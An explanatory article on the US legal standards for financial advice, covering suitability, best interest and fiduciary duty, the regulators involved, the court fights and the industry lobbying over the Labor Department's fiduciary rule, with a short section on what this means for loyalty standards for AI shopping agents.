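# What the fight over fiduciary rules for financial advisers predicts for AI agent loyalty standards

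## What do suitability, best interest and fiduciary duty each require?

A fiduciary is a person or company, such as a trustee, that legally owes duties of loyalty and care to someone who relies on them. In American finance, only some of the people who give advice are fiduciaries, and for more than fifteen years federal regulators have tried to extend the duty to everyone who sells retirement advice. Courts struck down the Labor Department's rule in 2018 and its successor in March 2026. Brokers who advise ordinary customers must now meet a "best interest" standard, which is stricter than the older suitability standard but less strict than a fiduciary duty. A similar question has since come up about companies whose AI agents shop, book and manage money for consumers, most directly in the AI AGENT Act, a bill that reached the Senate in July 2026.

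### Who gives advice, and how they earn their money

Savers in the US get financial advice mainly from brokers, investment advisers and insurance agents. Brokers carry out securities trades for customers and recommend trades as part of that service. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation Best Interest (Reg BI)*, a briefing for members of Congress, describes their traditional business as a series of separate recommendations, each of which earns a commission when the customer trades. Investment advisers sell advice, usually as a continuing service, for a fixed fee or a yearly percentage of the assets they manage. Insurance agents sell annuities, contracts that turn savings into later payments, and usually earn commissions too.

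Brokers and advisers look much alike to outsiders. Brokers began to offer retirement planning in the late 1980s, many firms now register as both broker and adviser, and brokers use titles such as "financial advisor" and "financial consultant". Surveys cited by the Congressional Research Service found that customers often could not tell the two apart and did not know what each owed them. The balance between the two businesses also shifted toward advisers. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, had over 6,000 broker firms and about 9,000 adviser firms on its register. By 2018, the Service reports, there were fewer than 4,000 broker firms and more than 13,000 adviser firms.

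A seller paid by commission earns money only if the customer buys, and often earns more from one purchase than another. This creates a conflict of interest, because the best advice is sometimes to do nothing or to buy the cheapest fund, and a seller who says so gives up income. Even an honest broker paid this way has a conflict under the SEC's rule for brokers, *Regulation best interest* (eCFR), which defines one as an interest that might incline a broker, "consciously or unconsciously", toward a recommendation that is not disinterested.

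Fees based on a percentage of assets also create conflicts, and commissions can suit some customers better. An adviser who charges such a fee earns nothing on money that stays in an employer's plan, and so gains when the client moves it. A customer who trades once a year may pay less in commissions than in annual fees. Judge Edith Jones (2018) noted in *Chamber of Commerce of the U.S. v. U.S. Dep't of Labor*, which struck down the Labor Department's first rule, that the department itself had recognized a preference for commissions among millions of people with small individual retirement accounts (IRAs), which a person holds outside any employer's plan.

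The legal duty of care requires an adviser to act with the skill and diligence of a competent person in the same position. The legal duty of loyalty requires an adviser to serve the client's interests, rather than the adviser's own or a third party's, when they conflict. An adviser with no stake in the sale who recommends a bad fund without reading its prospectus breaches the duty of care. An adviser who picks a reasonable fund because its manager pays a secret fee breaches the duty of loyalty, even if the client makes money.

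### Suitability

Suitability is the older standard for brokers, and is mostly a duty of care. It is set out in Rule 2111 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that brokers must join and that the SEC oversees. FINRA's guidance divides the standard into three obligations. First, the broker must understand the product and reasonably believe that it suits at least some investors. Second, the broker must reasonably believe that it suits this particular customer, given the customer's age, finances, other investments, tax status, goals, experience, time horizon, need for cash and tolerance for risk. Third, a broker who controls an account must not trade in it excessively. These obligations apply to each recommendation when the broker makes it, and the broker normally has no duty to monitor the investment afterwards.

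Suitability requires some loyalty, although people often describe it as requiring none. FINRA cites cases holding that a broker's recommendations must be consistent with the customer's best interests and that the broker may not put his or her own interests first. Its examples of violations include a broker who chose one product over another to collect a larger commission, one who urged customers to borrow so that they could buy more, and one who, to keep a job, recommended new issues that the firm was pushing. Under the same guidance, a broker need not recommend the least expensive product, provided the recommendation is suitable and the broker's own interests do not come first.

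The suitability rule is hard to enforce against a disloyal broker because dozens of products may suit the same customer, and the rule does not require the broker to find the best of them. A regulator has to show why the broker chose the expensive product, and the broker can nearly always point to some feature that the cheaper one lacked.

### Best interest

Since June 2020, the SEC's *Regulation Best Interest* (2019) has applied whenever a broker recommends securities to a person investing for personal or household purposes. FINRA's suitability standard, Rule 2111, still exists but no longer covers those recommendations, according to FINRA's *Suitability* page.

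The rule requires a broker to act in the customer's best interest when making a recommendation, without placing the broker's own financial or other interest ahead of the customer's. A broker meets this standard by meeting four narrower obligations, on disclosure, care, conflicts of interest and compliance. The rule defines "retail customer" and "conflict of interest" but not "best interest".

The SEC and its critics disagree about how much the rule changed. The SEC said it went "beyond existing suitability obligations". Critics, according to the Congressional Research Service, argued that it effectively preserved suitability and left harmful conflicts in place. The wording partly supports the SEC. Rule 2111 did not require brokers to disclose conflicts in writing, and the new care obligation explicitly requires them to understand and weigh costs as well as risks and rewards. But FINRA cases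 already barred brokers from putting their own interests first, and commissions remain lawful.

The phrase "best interest" is a poor guide to which standard applies, because it appears in FINRA's account of suitability, the title of the SEC's rule for brokers, the SEC's description of what investment advisers owe as fiduciaries, and the Labor Department's conditions for fiduciaries who take commissions. The standards differ in how long the duty lasts, what the professional must do about a conflict of interest, and who owes the duty.

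### Fiduciary duty under the Advisers Act

Investment advisers owe a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, the last in a series of securities laws that followed the crash of 1929. The Act does not spell out the duty. It excludes brokers whose advice is "solely incidental" to their brokerage business and who receive no special compensation for it. The split between advisers and brokers dates from that exclusion.

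In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court read the fiduciary duty into the Act. Capital Gains mailed a monthly investment report to about 5,000 subscribers, who paid $18 a year. Six times between March and November 1960, the firm bought shares shortly before recommending them as a long-term investment, then sold them at a profit after the price rose within days of the mailing. It did not tell its subscribers. When the SEC asked for an injunction to make the firm disclose the practice, the lower courts refused because the agency had not proved that the firm intended to injure clients or that clients had actually lost anything.

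The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Arthur Goldberg's opinion relied on the study behind the Act, in which advisers had warned that a financial stake could bias their advice without their noticing. The Court concluded that Congress had recognized advisers as fiduciaries and meant to eliminate, or at least expose, every conflict that might bias their advice. An adviser who secretly trades on the effect of a recommendation may choose a stock to profit from its jump next week, over one with better long-run prospects for the client. The client is entitled to know whether the adviser is serving "two masters", and it did not matter that the firm claimed to believe in its own recommendations.

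Although the Court's reasoning was strict, its remedy went no further than disclosure, which was all the SEC had requested. Some advisers had told the SEC before 1940 that trading in clients' securities should stop altogether, but the Court said it "need not go that far". Advisers' federal duty of loyalty still works largely through disclosure and consent.

The fullest modern statement of advisers' fiduciary duty is the SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019). It applies to firms that then handled about 41 million client accounts, as well as to smaller advisers. The duty of care requires an adviser to give advice in the client's best interest after a reasonable inquiry into the client's objectives, seek good terms when choosing who executes trades, and monitor the client's position as long as the relationship calls for it. The duty of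 loyalty requires an adviser to either eliminate a conflict or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent. Disclosing that the firm "may" have a conflict is inadequate when the conflict already exists. If a conflict is too complex for an ordinary client to understand, the adviser must eliminate it or reduce it until disclosure allows informed consent.

Even a sophisticated client cannot waive the fiduciary duty as a whole. A client can consent to a conflict, but the adviser must still act in the client's best interest. The SEC softened its wording before adopting the final version. Its 2018 draft required an adviser to "put its client's interest first". After an industry group objected that this was a different and stricter test, the SEC adopted a version that forbids an adviser to subordinate the client's interest to its own.

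### ERISA and the five-part test

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which governs workplace retirement plans, imposes a second, stricter fiduciary duty. It requires loyalty and prudence, ERISA's word for care, and restricts conflicted pay even when the adviser discloses it. As Jones summarized the statute, a fiduciary may not accept a commission from a third party, or any pay that varies with the advice, unless an exemption allows it. The tax code applies the limits on conflicted pay to IRAs, but the statutory duties of loyalty and prudence do not cover them.

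Everything therefore turns on who counts as a fiduciary. The statute includes anyone who gives investment advice "for a fee or other compensation", and in 1975 the Labor Department narrowed those words with a test of five parts. Sidley's *Out With the New, In With the Old* (2026), a law firm's note on the test's return to force, numbers them in this order:

1. The person advises the plan on the value of securities or other property, or recommends investing in, buying or selling them.
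2. The person does this "on a regular basis".
3. The person does it under a mutual agreement, arrangement or understanding with the plan, which need not be in writing.
4. The understanding is that the advice will serve as "a primary basis" for the plan's investment decisions.
5. The understanding is also that the advice will be individualized to the plan's particular needs.

All five conditions must hold. The regulation's only other route to fiduciary status covers people who give such advice and also have discretion to buy and sell for the plan. The same definition governs IRAs. In March 2026, the Department of Labor's notice *Retirement Security Rule* (2026) restored the 1975 text to the federal code after the courts vacated the department's latest replacement.

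The test can exclude advice about a rollover, which moves savings from a workplace plan into an IRA, commonly when the saver changes jobs or retires. This advice often comes from someone the saver has just met. The second part of the test requires advice on a regular basis, so advice given in a single meeting fails regardless of the other four parts. The result changes only if the person had already been advising the saver regularly about the plan, or takes on that role in a way that a court would recognize.

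Jones gave the fourth part as another reason one-time rollovers fell outside, describing it as a requirement that the advice be "the" primary basis for a decision. The regulation's wording is "a primary basis", and the Department of Labor's *1975 Fiduciary Rule* (1975) explained this as an expectation that the advice would be "one of the primary bases" for investing. On that reading, a saver could rely on several people at once, and rollovers are excluded mainly by the regular-basis requirement. The department tried to loosen that requirement through guidance in 2020 and 2021. Federal district courts in Florida (2023) and Texas (2025) vacated the guidance, and the department now treats the whole 2020 explanation as void.

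### One rollover under each standard

Suppose a saver has $200,000 in a workplace plan that costs 0.2% a year. A salesperson who works on commission recommends rolling it over into an IRA and buying a product that costs 1.2%. Assume the investments earn 5% a year before costs either way, and the saver neither adds nor withdraws money. In the plan, the savings grow at 4.8% a year and reach about $511,000 after 20 years ($200,000 × 1.048²⁰). In the new product, they grow at 3.8% and reach about $422,000 ($200,000 × 1.038²⁰).

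The difference is about $89,000, which is hard to foresee when the first-year costs are roughly $2,400 for the new product and $400 for the old one. To leave the saver equally well off, the new product would have to earn one percentage point more every year before costs, or come with services worth as much.

Before 2020, the **suitability** standard required a broker in this position to understand the product, ask about the saver's circumstances and have reasonable grounds to think the product fitted them. A diversified fund with a sensible level of risk would probably have passed. Cost was one factor among many, and the rule's core wording did not require a comparison with the plan the saver was about to leave. A broker who recommended the switch to earn the commission broke the rule, but someone had to prove that motive.

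**Best interest.** Today the broker must disclose the costs and the conflict in writing and have a reasonable basis to believe that both the rollover and the new account are in the saver's best interest. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* (2022) says that a broker must always consider cost and, in the staff's view, would find it hard to form a reasonable belief without considering leaving the money in the plan, which means finding out what the plan costs. The saver's stated preference for a new account is not enough to justify the recommendation.

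A higher price can still be justified. The bulletin lists factors that may count, including services, investment choices, penalty-free withdrawals and protection from creditors, but it leaves to judgment how strong such a reason must be to outweigh $89,000. The bulletin also has no legal force of its own. The broker keeps the commission and normally has no duty to review the account again. An insurance agent without a securities license is subject to state insurance law instead of this rule.

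**Fiduciary duty under the Advisers Act.** If the salesperson acts as an investment adviser, the duty expressly covers advice to roll over. The adviser must consider every type of account the firm offers and tell the saver if none of them is in the saver's best interest. The adviser must also explain the commission in enough detail for the saver to consent to it or refuse. The duty continues for as long as the relationship does. But the SEC does not require the lowest-cost product here either, so the adviser may still recommend the 1.2% product if other factors reasonably outweigh its price.

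For this decision, then, best interest and the Advisers Act duty differ little. The SEC staff wrote that the two "generally yield substantially similar results". They differ more clearly after the sale, when an adviser with a continuing mandate must keep checking whether the account still makes sense.

**Fiduciary duty under ERISA.** ERISA prohibits the commission unless the firm qualifies for a prohibited transaction exemption, which is Labor Department permission to take such pay on stated conditions. Under the exemption the department republished in 2026, the firm must acknowledge in writing that it is a fiduciary, charge no more than reasonable compensation, and avoid incentives that push staff to put themselves first. It must also give the saver its specific reasons for recommending the rollover, which here means explaining in writing why the saver should pay six times as much. Each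 year, a senior executive must certify a review of the firm's compliance.

For many people, a rollover is the largest financial decision they will ever make on someone else's advice, but the strictest of these standards usually does not apply to it. In the ordinary case, the salesperson meets the saver only once, so the five-part test is not satisfied.

### When software does the choosing

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks for a user, such as comparing products, booking travel and paying. Its provider, the company that offers it, controls how it behaves and may earn money from the sellers it selects. Like the saver with the rollover, a person who tells an agent to find a hotel relies on a choice that someone else had a financial reason to influence, and sees little of the options the software passed over. Moving a user toward a choice because it benefits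 the provider or its partners is usually called steering. US law already partly addresses software that gives investment advice. The SEC holds automated investment advisers, or "robo-advisers", to the same fiduciary duty as human ones, and the Department of Labor withholds its exemption from advice that a website generates with no human adviser involved. Those provisions do not cover an agent that picks a hotel or a phone plan. Whether its provider should owe the user a suitable choice, the best available one or outright loyalty is still an open question.

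## Why did no single regulator have power over investment advice?

Congress never passed a general law on financial advice. Between the 1930s and the 1970s, it passed separate laws on securities, insurance and pensions, and put different officials in charge of each. A person who advises a saver can fall under one or more of these laws, depending on what the saver buys and which account holds it.

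### Who regulates what

Brokers answer to the SEC under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and to FINRA, and their salespeople also register with state securities regulators. No industry body like FINRA oversees investment advisers. Advisory firms that manage more than $110 million register with the SEC, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the states generally supervise those managing $25 million to $110 million.

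The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 made the states the primary regulators of insurance. State insurance commissioners draft model rules together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, but a model rule has no legal force in a state until that state adopts it, and states often change the text first.

Annuities sit on the border between insurance and securities. A fixed annuity pays a guaranteed amount and counts only as insurance. A variable annuity pays according to the performance of a portfolio of investments, and the Supreme Court decided in 1959 that it is a security too. An indexed annuity combines a guaranteed minimum with a return tied to a stock index, and the Congressional Research Service's *Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 151A and Annuities* (2010) describes a long fight over which side of the border it belongs on. The states won, so the position today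 is roughly this:

| What the saver buys | Who supervises the seller |
|---|---|
| A mutual fund, through a broker | SEC and FINRA, with state securities regulators |
| The same fund, through an investment adviser | SEC for larger firms, a state for smaller ones |
| A variable annuity | SEC and FINRA, with the state insurance commissioner |
| A fixed or indexed annuity | The state insurance commissioner |

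The regulator also depends on the type of account. The Labor Department oversees workplace retirement plans, while the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax authority within the Treasury, enforces rules against pay that gives advisers a conflict of interest in individual retirement accounts (IRAs).

While the saver's $200,000 is in a workplace plan, both the saver and the Labor Department can sue a fiduciary who mishandles it. Once the money is in an IRA, neither can. A broker who then recommends a mutual fund must satisfy the SEC and FINRA. If the same broker also holds an insurance license and recommends an indexed annuity, the state insurance commissioner oversees that recommendation and the SEC's best interest rule does not apply, though the saver may notice no difference between the two conversations.

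### The broker exclusion

The line between brokers and investment advisers depends on how they are paid. The Investment Advisers Act excludes brokers only if their advice is "solely incidental" to brokerage and they receive no special compensation for it. Before 1940, some brokers charged only commissions on trades, while others charged a separate fee for advice, often a percentage of the customer's assets. Congress used this difference to separate the two businesses, and its committee reports described the excluded brokers as those who received "only brokerage commissions" for the transactions their advice accompanied.

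That test became awkward when brokers began to sell trading, advice and record-keeping as a package for a flat fee or a percentage of the account. The service resembled ordinary brokerage, but the fee was special compensation, so on a plain reading these brokers had become investment advisers with a fiduciary duty. In 1999 the SEC proposed to exempt them and said it would act as though the exemption were already in force. It adopted a final rule in 2005, provided that the advice remained incidental and brokers made specific disclosures to customers.

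The Financial Planning Association, a professional body with more than 27,000 members, sued the SEC. Many of its members were investment advisers, and they objected that brokers could now compete for their customers without the same obligations. Consumer groups and the association of state securities regulators supported the challenge.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the rule two to one. The SEC had relied on a clause that let it exempt "such other persons not within the intent of this paragraph". In *Financial Planning Association v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2007), Judge Judith Rogers held that Congress had already dealt with brokers in a separate clause, so brokers who failed its conditions could not be "other persons". Rogers added that in 65 years the SEC had never used the "other persons" clause to widen an exemption Congress had written. Judge Merrick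 Garland dissented, arguing that "other persons" could just as well mean anyone who did not qualify under the earlier clauses, and that the court should have deferred to the SEC where the statute was ambiguous.

The decision brought fee-based accounts back under the Advisers Act, but it did not affect brokers who earned commissions, because the statute excludes them. Whether a broker owed a fiduciary duty therefore still depended on how the client paid.

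### ERISA's two halves

Congress divided authority differently in ERISA. Title I, which covers plans sponsored by employers and unions, gives the Labor Department wide regulatory authority. It also lets the department, plan participants and their beneficiaries sue a fiduciary who breaches the duties of loyalty and prudence.

Title II created IRAs and put them in the tax code, where a breach has much lighter consequences. As Jones described it, the Treasury, acting through the IRS, may charge an excise tax on a prohibited transaction. That tax goes to the government, so even perfect enforcement would not repay a saver who bought an overpriced product. Title I's duties do not extend to IRAs, and Title II gives their owners no right to sue under federal law, though they may have claims under state law.

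In 1978, President Jimmy Carter's Reorganization Plan No. 4 gave the Labor Department most of the Treasury's power to interpret these tax rules and grant exemptions from them. The Treasury continued to collect the tax. The Labor Department could therefore decide who counted as a fiduciary to an IRA and under what conditions that person could take a commission, but it could not bring a case against someone who broke the rules.

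This arrangement mattered little while most retirement money sat in workplace plans. IRAs then grew enormously, and the baby boomers began to retire and roll their savings over. Each rollover moved money from the title of ERISA that gave the Labor Department full authority to the title under which it could only define terms and grant exemptions. The department's one strong power over IRAs was to attach conditions to an exemption that sellers needed, and the court that struck down its 2016 rule later treated the division between the two titles as a limit on that power.

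### Indexed annuities stay with the states

Insurers began selling indexed annuities in the mid-1990s. State law generally required them to guarantee at least 87.5% of the premiums, growing at 1% to 3% a year. Insurers also credited interest based on the performance of an index such as the S&P 500, usually over the past year. Buyers had some protection against loss but could not know their return in advance, and they typically faced heavy charges if they cancelled early. By 2007, annual sales had reached $24.8 billion, and 58 companies offered 322 versions.

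The SEC worried that people without a securities license were selling indexed annuities, which are tied to the stock market, often to older customers. In December 2008 it adopted Rule 151A, which would have treated an indexed annuity as a security whenever the buyer was more likely than not to receive more than the guaranteed minimum. Insurers would have had to register those annuities and give buyers a prospectus. Sellers would have had to register as brokers or work through a brokerage firm, which would have brought them under FINRA and its suitability standard.

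The SEC received more than 4,800 letters, most of which opposed the rule or asked for more time. Eighteen members of Congress, led by Representative Gregory Meeks, asked for a longer comment period. Opponents argued that these products were insurance, that the states already regulated them well, and that a second set of rules would raise costs for little benefit. In June 2009, Meeks and Senator Benjamin Nelson introduced identical bills to annul the rule, but neither received a hearing.

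A coalition of insurers and trade groups sued on the day the SEC published the final rule. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners joined the challenge, so insurance regulators sided with the companies they supervised against a federal agency. AARP, the lobby for older Americans, supported the SEC. Eugene Scalia argued the insurers' case and later argued for the business groups that got the Labor Department's 2016 rule struck down.

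The SEC won on the main legal question. In *American Equity Investment Life Insurance Company v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Chief Judge David Sentelle (2010) accepted that the uncertain return exposed buyers to investment risk, and that the SEC could reasonably classify the annuity as a security. But the law also required the SEC to consider the rule's effect on efficiency, competition and capital formation, and Sentelle found its reasoning inadequate. The SEC had predicted that the rule would increase competition by making the law clear, but Sentelle answered that any rule would do that, including one that left regulation of the annuities to the states. The SEC also had not examined how much disclosure and protection buyers already had under state law, so it had no baseline for claiming that its rule would improve them.

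The court sent the rule back for better analysis in July 2009, then vacated it on July 12, 2010. The SEC could in principle have fixed its economic analysis and tried again, since the court had upheld its reading of the statute. Within days, Congress removed most of that possibility with section 989J of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law that followed the 2008 crisis. Senator Tom Harkin had offered the section as an amendment while House and Senate negotiators settled the act's final text. It directs the SEC to treat an annuity as exempt if its value does not depend on a separate investment account, it meets standard rules protecting customers who cancel, and its sale meets the commissioners' model rule on suitability or something stricter.

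The suitability condition protected buyers less than it might seem to. The Congressional Research Service reported that 32 states had adopted the model in substantially similar form as of January 2010, and section 989J let an insurer meet the condition through its own practices in states that had not adopted it. President Barack Obama signed the act on July 21, nine days after the court vacated Rule 151A, and the SEC later withdrew the rule.

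### What Dodd-Frank offered the SEC

The law that kept indexed annuities from the SEC also gave the agency new power over brokers. In 2009 the Treasury had recommended legislation to put brokers who give investment advice under the same fiduciary obligations as advisers, and the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, had called for the same change. Congress divided over the idea, as Seitzinger (2015) describes in *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act*. The House bill would have harmonized the standards, while the Senate bill would have required the SEC to study the existing ones and begin rulemaking on any gaps it found. The compromise, section 913, required a study within six months but let the SEC decide whether to write a rule.

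The central provision, now in the U.S. Code (2017), provides that the SEC "may" hold brokers to the same standard as investment advisers when they give retail customers personalized advice about securities. Its terms also protected the brokers' business. Taking a commission would not by itself breach the standard. Selling only the firm's own products would not either, although the SEC could make the firm disclose the limited range and obtain the customer's consent. A broker would have no continuing duty after giving the advice.

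Another, stricter part of section 913 let the SEC require both brokers and advisers to act in the customer's best interest "without regard to the financial or other interest" of the person giving the advice. Read literally, that standard would be hard to meet for anyone who earns more from one recommendation than another, but customers could consent to conflicts that the seller disclosed. Congress thus let the SEC choose between a fairly demanding duty and one that would allow commissions with good disclosure.

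In a January 2011 study, SEC staff recommended a uniform fiduciary standard for personalized advice to retail investors, "no less stringent" than the one advisers already owed (SEC, 2011). Their main reason was that customers were confused by legal distinctions that the staff thought they should not have to work out. The staff also wanted customers to keep their choice of fee structures, and a legal summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance noted that the proposed duty would not require firms to eliminate any particular conflict of interest.

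Two of the five commissioners opposed releasing the study to Congress in that form. In *Statement Regarding Study On Investment Advisers And Broker-Dealers*, Casey and Paredes (2011) objected that the staff had not shown that customers did systematically worse under one set of rules than the other. They accepted that confusion was serious, but argued that nobody had measured what it cost investors and that a new standard could add to it. They also feared heavier regulation would leave savers with fewer advisers and higher prices.

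The staff had worked to a six-month deadline, and the criticism of their evidence had merit. The D.C. Circuit had also vacated the annuity rule for weak economic analysis only half a year earlier, so a rule on brokers without better data would have been vulnerable to challenge in court. But Congress had set no deadline for a rule, as Casey and Paredes also pointed out, so a call for more research could postpone one indefinitely. Mary Jo White, who later chaired the SEC, endorsed a uniform fiduciary duty in March 2015, but the agency proposed no such rule under her or Schapiro. It did not adopt a standard for brokers until 2019, when it chose a best-interest standard instead of a uniform fiduciary duty.

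### Choosing a regulator

Divided authority gave firms two ways to choose who regulated them. They could change what they sold. For example, a salesperson who wanted to avoid the SEC and FINRA could sell indexed annuities on an insurance license. Firms could also support one regulator against another in Washington, as insurers did when they joined state commissioners in defending state supervision.

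The brokerage industry had historically opposed a fiduciary duty, according to a document published by House Financial Services Committee Democrats. But when the SEC staff recommended one in 2011, the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, the main trade group for brokers, welcomed it. The group called the staff's approach "workable", according to Financial Planning's *SEC Recommends Uniform Fiduciary Standard*.

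Brokers most likely preferred an SEC fiduciary standard because the alternative was stricter about commissions. The Labor Department had begun work on a wider definition of a fiduciary in 2010, and under ERISA a fiduciary may not take a commission without an exemption. Section 913 started from the position that commissions were acceptable. A broker who expected to become a fiduciary under one standard or the other therefore had good reason to prefer the SEC's, and supporting it carried little risk while the SEC had no obligation to write it. One welcoming statement, made "upon initial review", cannot prove that brokers reasoned this way, but the difference in how the two standards treated commissions would explain their preference.

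Firms could not always get the regulator they wanted. The SEC supported brokers with fee-based accounts, but they still lost in court in 2007 because a rival profession had standing to sue and the statute did not support the brokers' position.

The division of powers hindered the agencies that wanted a stricter standard more than the others. After 2010 the SEC had the most suitable statute. It covered brokers directly, whichever account the customer used, and the SEC could enforce it alone. But the statute applied only to securities, the commissioners disagreed about using it, and the SEC had just told Congress that it lacked the resources to oversee the advisers it already regulated. State insurance commissioners had the fullest authority over annuities and had gone to court to keep the SEC out. The Labor Department was the most willing to act, and for IRAs, where rollovers end up, it could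 define who was a fiduciary but had to leave enforcement to the IRS.

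## How did industry fight the Labor Department's rule from 2010 to 2017?

The Labor Department took almost six years to finalize its wider definition of a fiduciary, and brokerages, fund companies and life insurers fought it throughout. The department abandoned its first version in 2011 and softened its second. Congress voted to annul the final rule in 2016, but President Obama vetoed the resolution. After the election, President Trump ordered the department to reconsider the rule.

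### The first proposal, 2010 to 2011

The Labor Department published its first proposal on October 22, 2010. Critics said it would make people who advised on IRAs fiduciaries for the first time, restrict their commissions and expose them to lawsuits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Labor's 2016 Fiduciary Rule*, the department received 202 comments by February 2011 and another 114 after a public hearing in March. Members of the House and Senate sent 45 of the 114.

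Complaints about the rule came from both parties, InvestmentNews reported in *DOL* (2011). The brokers' trade group, the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), objected that the department had not properly weighed costs against benefits. Fidelity, MetLife, Charles Schwab and other firms spent several million dollars lobbying on the issue that year, according to Type Investigations (2013).

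On September 19, 2011, the department announced that it would start over and publish a new proposal in early 2012. In its press release, *US Labor Department's EBSA to re-propose rule on definition of a fiduciary*, it attributed the decision partly to requests from members of Congress. By then, officials had held more than three dozen meetings with interested parties. They addressed most of the industry's complaints by promising a fuller economic analysis, a definition limited to individualized advice, and exemptions that would let brokers keep earning commissions.

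Phyllis Borzi, the official in charge of the rule, blamed the retreat on political pressure and heavy lobbying by large companies. BenefitsPRO's *What really killed the DOL's fiduciary rule* (2011) disputed that explanation, though it congratulated the industry on its lobbying. The department had other reasons to retreat. Obama had told agencies in a January 2011 executive order to avoid unjustified costs, and the D.C. Circuit had vacated the SEC's annuity rule in July 2010 for poor economic analysis. A proposal with similarly poor analysis might not have survived in court even if nobody had lobbied against it.

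### The second proposal and its supporters

The new proposal appeared in April 2015, three years later than promised. Thomas Perez, who became labor secretary in 2013, had made it a priority, and this time the administration organized support before publishing the proposal. InvestmentNews' *How AARP helped Obama thwart Wall Street on DOL fiduciary rule* (2016), drawing on hundreds of pages of released emails, describes months of coordination with AARP, which had 38 million members. Obama announced the rule's revival at AARP's headquarters. AARP and department staff traded guest lists for that event and drafted questions for Perez to answer at another. An AARP lobbyist also asked the department how to package the 26,000 signatures the group had collected.

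Officials also began to talk less about fiduciaries and more about conflicts of interest, which the White House estimated were costing savers $17 billion a year. The Consumer Federation of America, the AFL-CIO labor federation and the advocacy group Better Markets supported the rule, as did a coalition of financial planners. SIFMA's president, Kenneth Bentsen, complained that politics had displaced careful rulemaking.

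The department took comments until July 2015, held about four days of hearings in August, and took more comments until September 24. The Congressional Research Service puts the total above 3,000 in one passage and above 6,000 in another. Neither figure is a good measure of public opinion. The brokerage TD Ameritrade posted a form letter against the rule online, and POGO's *Divided Loyalty*, an analysis by a government watchdog, found its text pasted into many of the comments. FreedomWorks, a group that campaigns for smaller government, ran a similar site. The Wall Street Journal later reported that some comments opposing the rule may have been fake, according to PLANADVISER's *Reporting Emerges that Many DOL Fiduciary Rule Comments Could Be Fake*.

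In July 2015, Representative Ann Wagner, a Missouri Republican, and colleagues from both parties also wrote to the department, suggesting that it propose the rule yet again. Wagner's office published the letter as *Bipartisan Group of Members Issue Letter to Labor Secretary Perez* (2015). By August, 12 Democratic senators had joined Republicans in urging changes, as Hilton (2015) reported in *DOL's Perez Defends Fiduciary Rule, Setting Up Legislative Challenge*. In September, 96 House Democrats signed a letter that raised concerns about the exemption for commissions. ThinkAdvisor's *Over Half of House Democrats Call for Changes in DOL Fiduciary Plan* (2015) described the letter as a call for revisions, while Better Markets' *Statement on More Than 90 House Democrats* (2015) described it as an endorsement of the rule.

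### What the lobbying records show

Trade groups must report what they spend on lobbying Congress. InvestmentNews' *Adviser groups step up lobbying as DOL rule nears completion* (2016) collected these figures:

| Group | Position on the rule | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIFMA (brokers) | Against | $7.5 million | $7.7 million |
| Investment Company Institute (fund companies) | Against | $5.2 million | $5.5 million |
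| National Association of Insurance and Financial Advisors | Against | $2.8 million | $2.4 million |
| Financial Services Institute (independent brokers) | Against | $685,151 | $829,152 |
| Insured Retirement Institute (annuities) | Against | $230,000 | $360,000 |
| AARP | For | $9 million | $7.6 million |
| Consumer Federation of America | For | $90,000 | $70,000 |
| Financial Planning Coalition | For | $50,000 | $40,000 |

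The five opponents spent about $16.8 million in 2015, only 2% more than the year before. The large groups lobby on many subjects, so most of that money may have had little to do with this rule. The two smallest opponents' spending is more clearly tied to the rule, because both increased it sharply and named the rule as a reason. The rule's supporters, excluding AARP, spent a combined $110,000.

These figures leave out lobbying by individual companies. Jeff Yamada, a financial adviser who supported the rule, included company spending in a late-2015 tally and estimated that opponents had spent $50 million and supporters $5 million, according to InvestmentNews' *Brokerage groups' higher spending on lobbying doesn't kill DOL fiduciary rule* (2016). His estimate is partisan, but the official records probably do understate the lobbying. Libgober and Carpenter's *Lawyers as Lobbyists* (2024) found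 that exceptions in the disclosure law let many of the most powerful advocates before agencies describe what they do as legal work and report none of it.

### Industry's case, in public and to investors

Most firms said they accepted a duty to act in the customer's best interest but objected to the department's version of it. They made three main arguments.

The argument that spread furthest in Congress was that the rule would hurt small savers. If brokers could no longer safely take commissions, they would charge annual fees instead, and people with modest accounts would either be unable to afford the fees or be unprofitable to serve. Evidence on whether this happened came later, after firms began to comply. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce extended the argument to small employers. Writing for the Chamber, Wong (2018) argued that these employers' plans cost more per worker to serve, so advisers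 facing higher costs would cut services or raise prices for them first. The Investment Company Institute added that the department had counted the harm done by conflicted advice but not the harm of having no advice.

The industry's second argument was cost, and the department's own estimates moved toward the industry's. In 2015 the department estimated that firms would spend between $2.7 billion and $5.7 billion over ten years. By 2016, after simplifying many of the requirements, it expected them to spend between $10.0 billion and $31.5 billion, with a central estimate of $16.1 billion. It still thought the rule worthwhile because it estimated that fixing one type of conflict in mutual funds would gain savers $33 billion to $36 billion over the same period. But its highest cost estimate was now close to its lowest estimate of those gains.

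Third, opponents wanted the SEC to go first. At a House hearing in September 2015, a witness praised Wagner's bill for letting the SEC take the lead, according to SIFMA's *HFSC Joint Subcommittee Hearing on DOL Fiduciary Proposal* (2015). The same broker often handles a customer's IRA and ordinary account, so one standard would be simpler than two. The department replied that Congress had deliberately set a higher standard for retirement savings, which receive tax advantages. Waiting for the SEC, which had no deadline, could also have taken years. Its timetable had already slipped in 2011 because members of Congress demanded more cost-benefit analysis.

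In February 2016, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2016) released a letter in which Warren and Representative Elijah Cummings, both Democrats, compared what four insurers had told the department with what they or their parent companies had told investors:

- **Lincoln National.** Its chief executive, Dennis Glass, called the proposal "burdensome and unworkable" in a comment letter. On an earnings call two months earlier, Glass had said "we don't see this as a significant hurdle" to growing the business.
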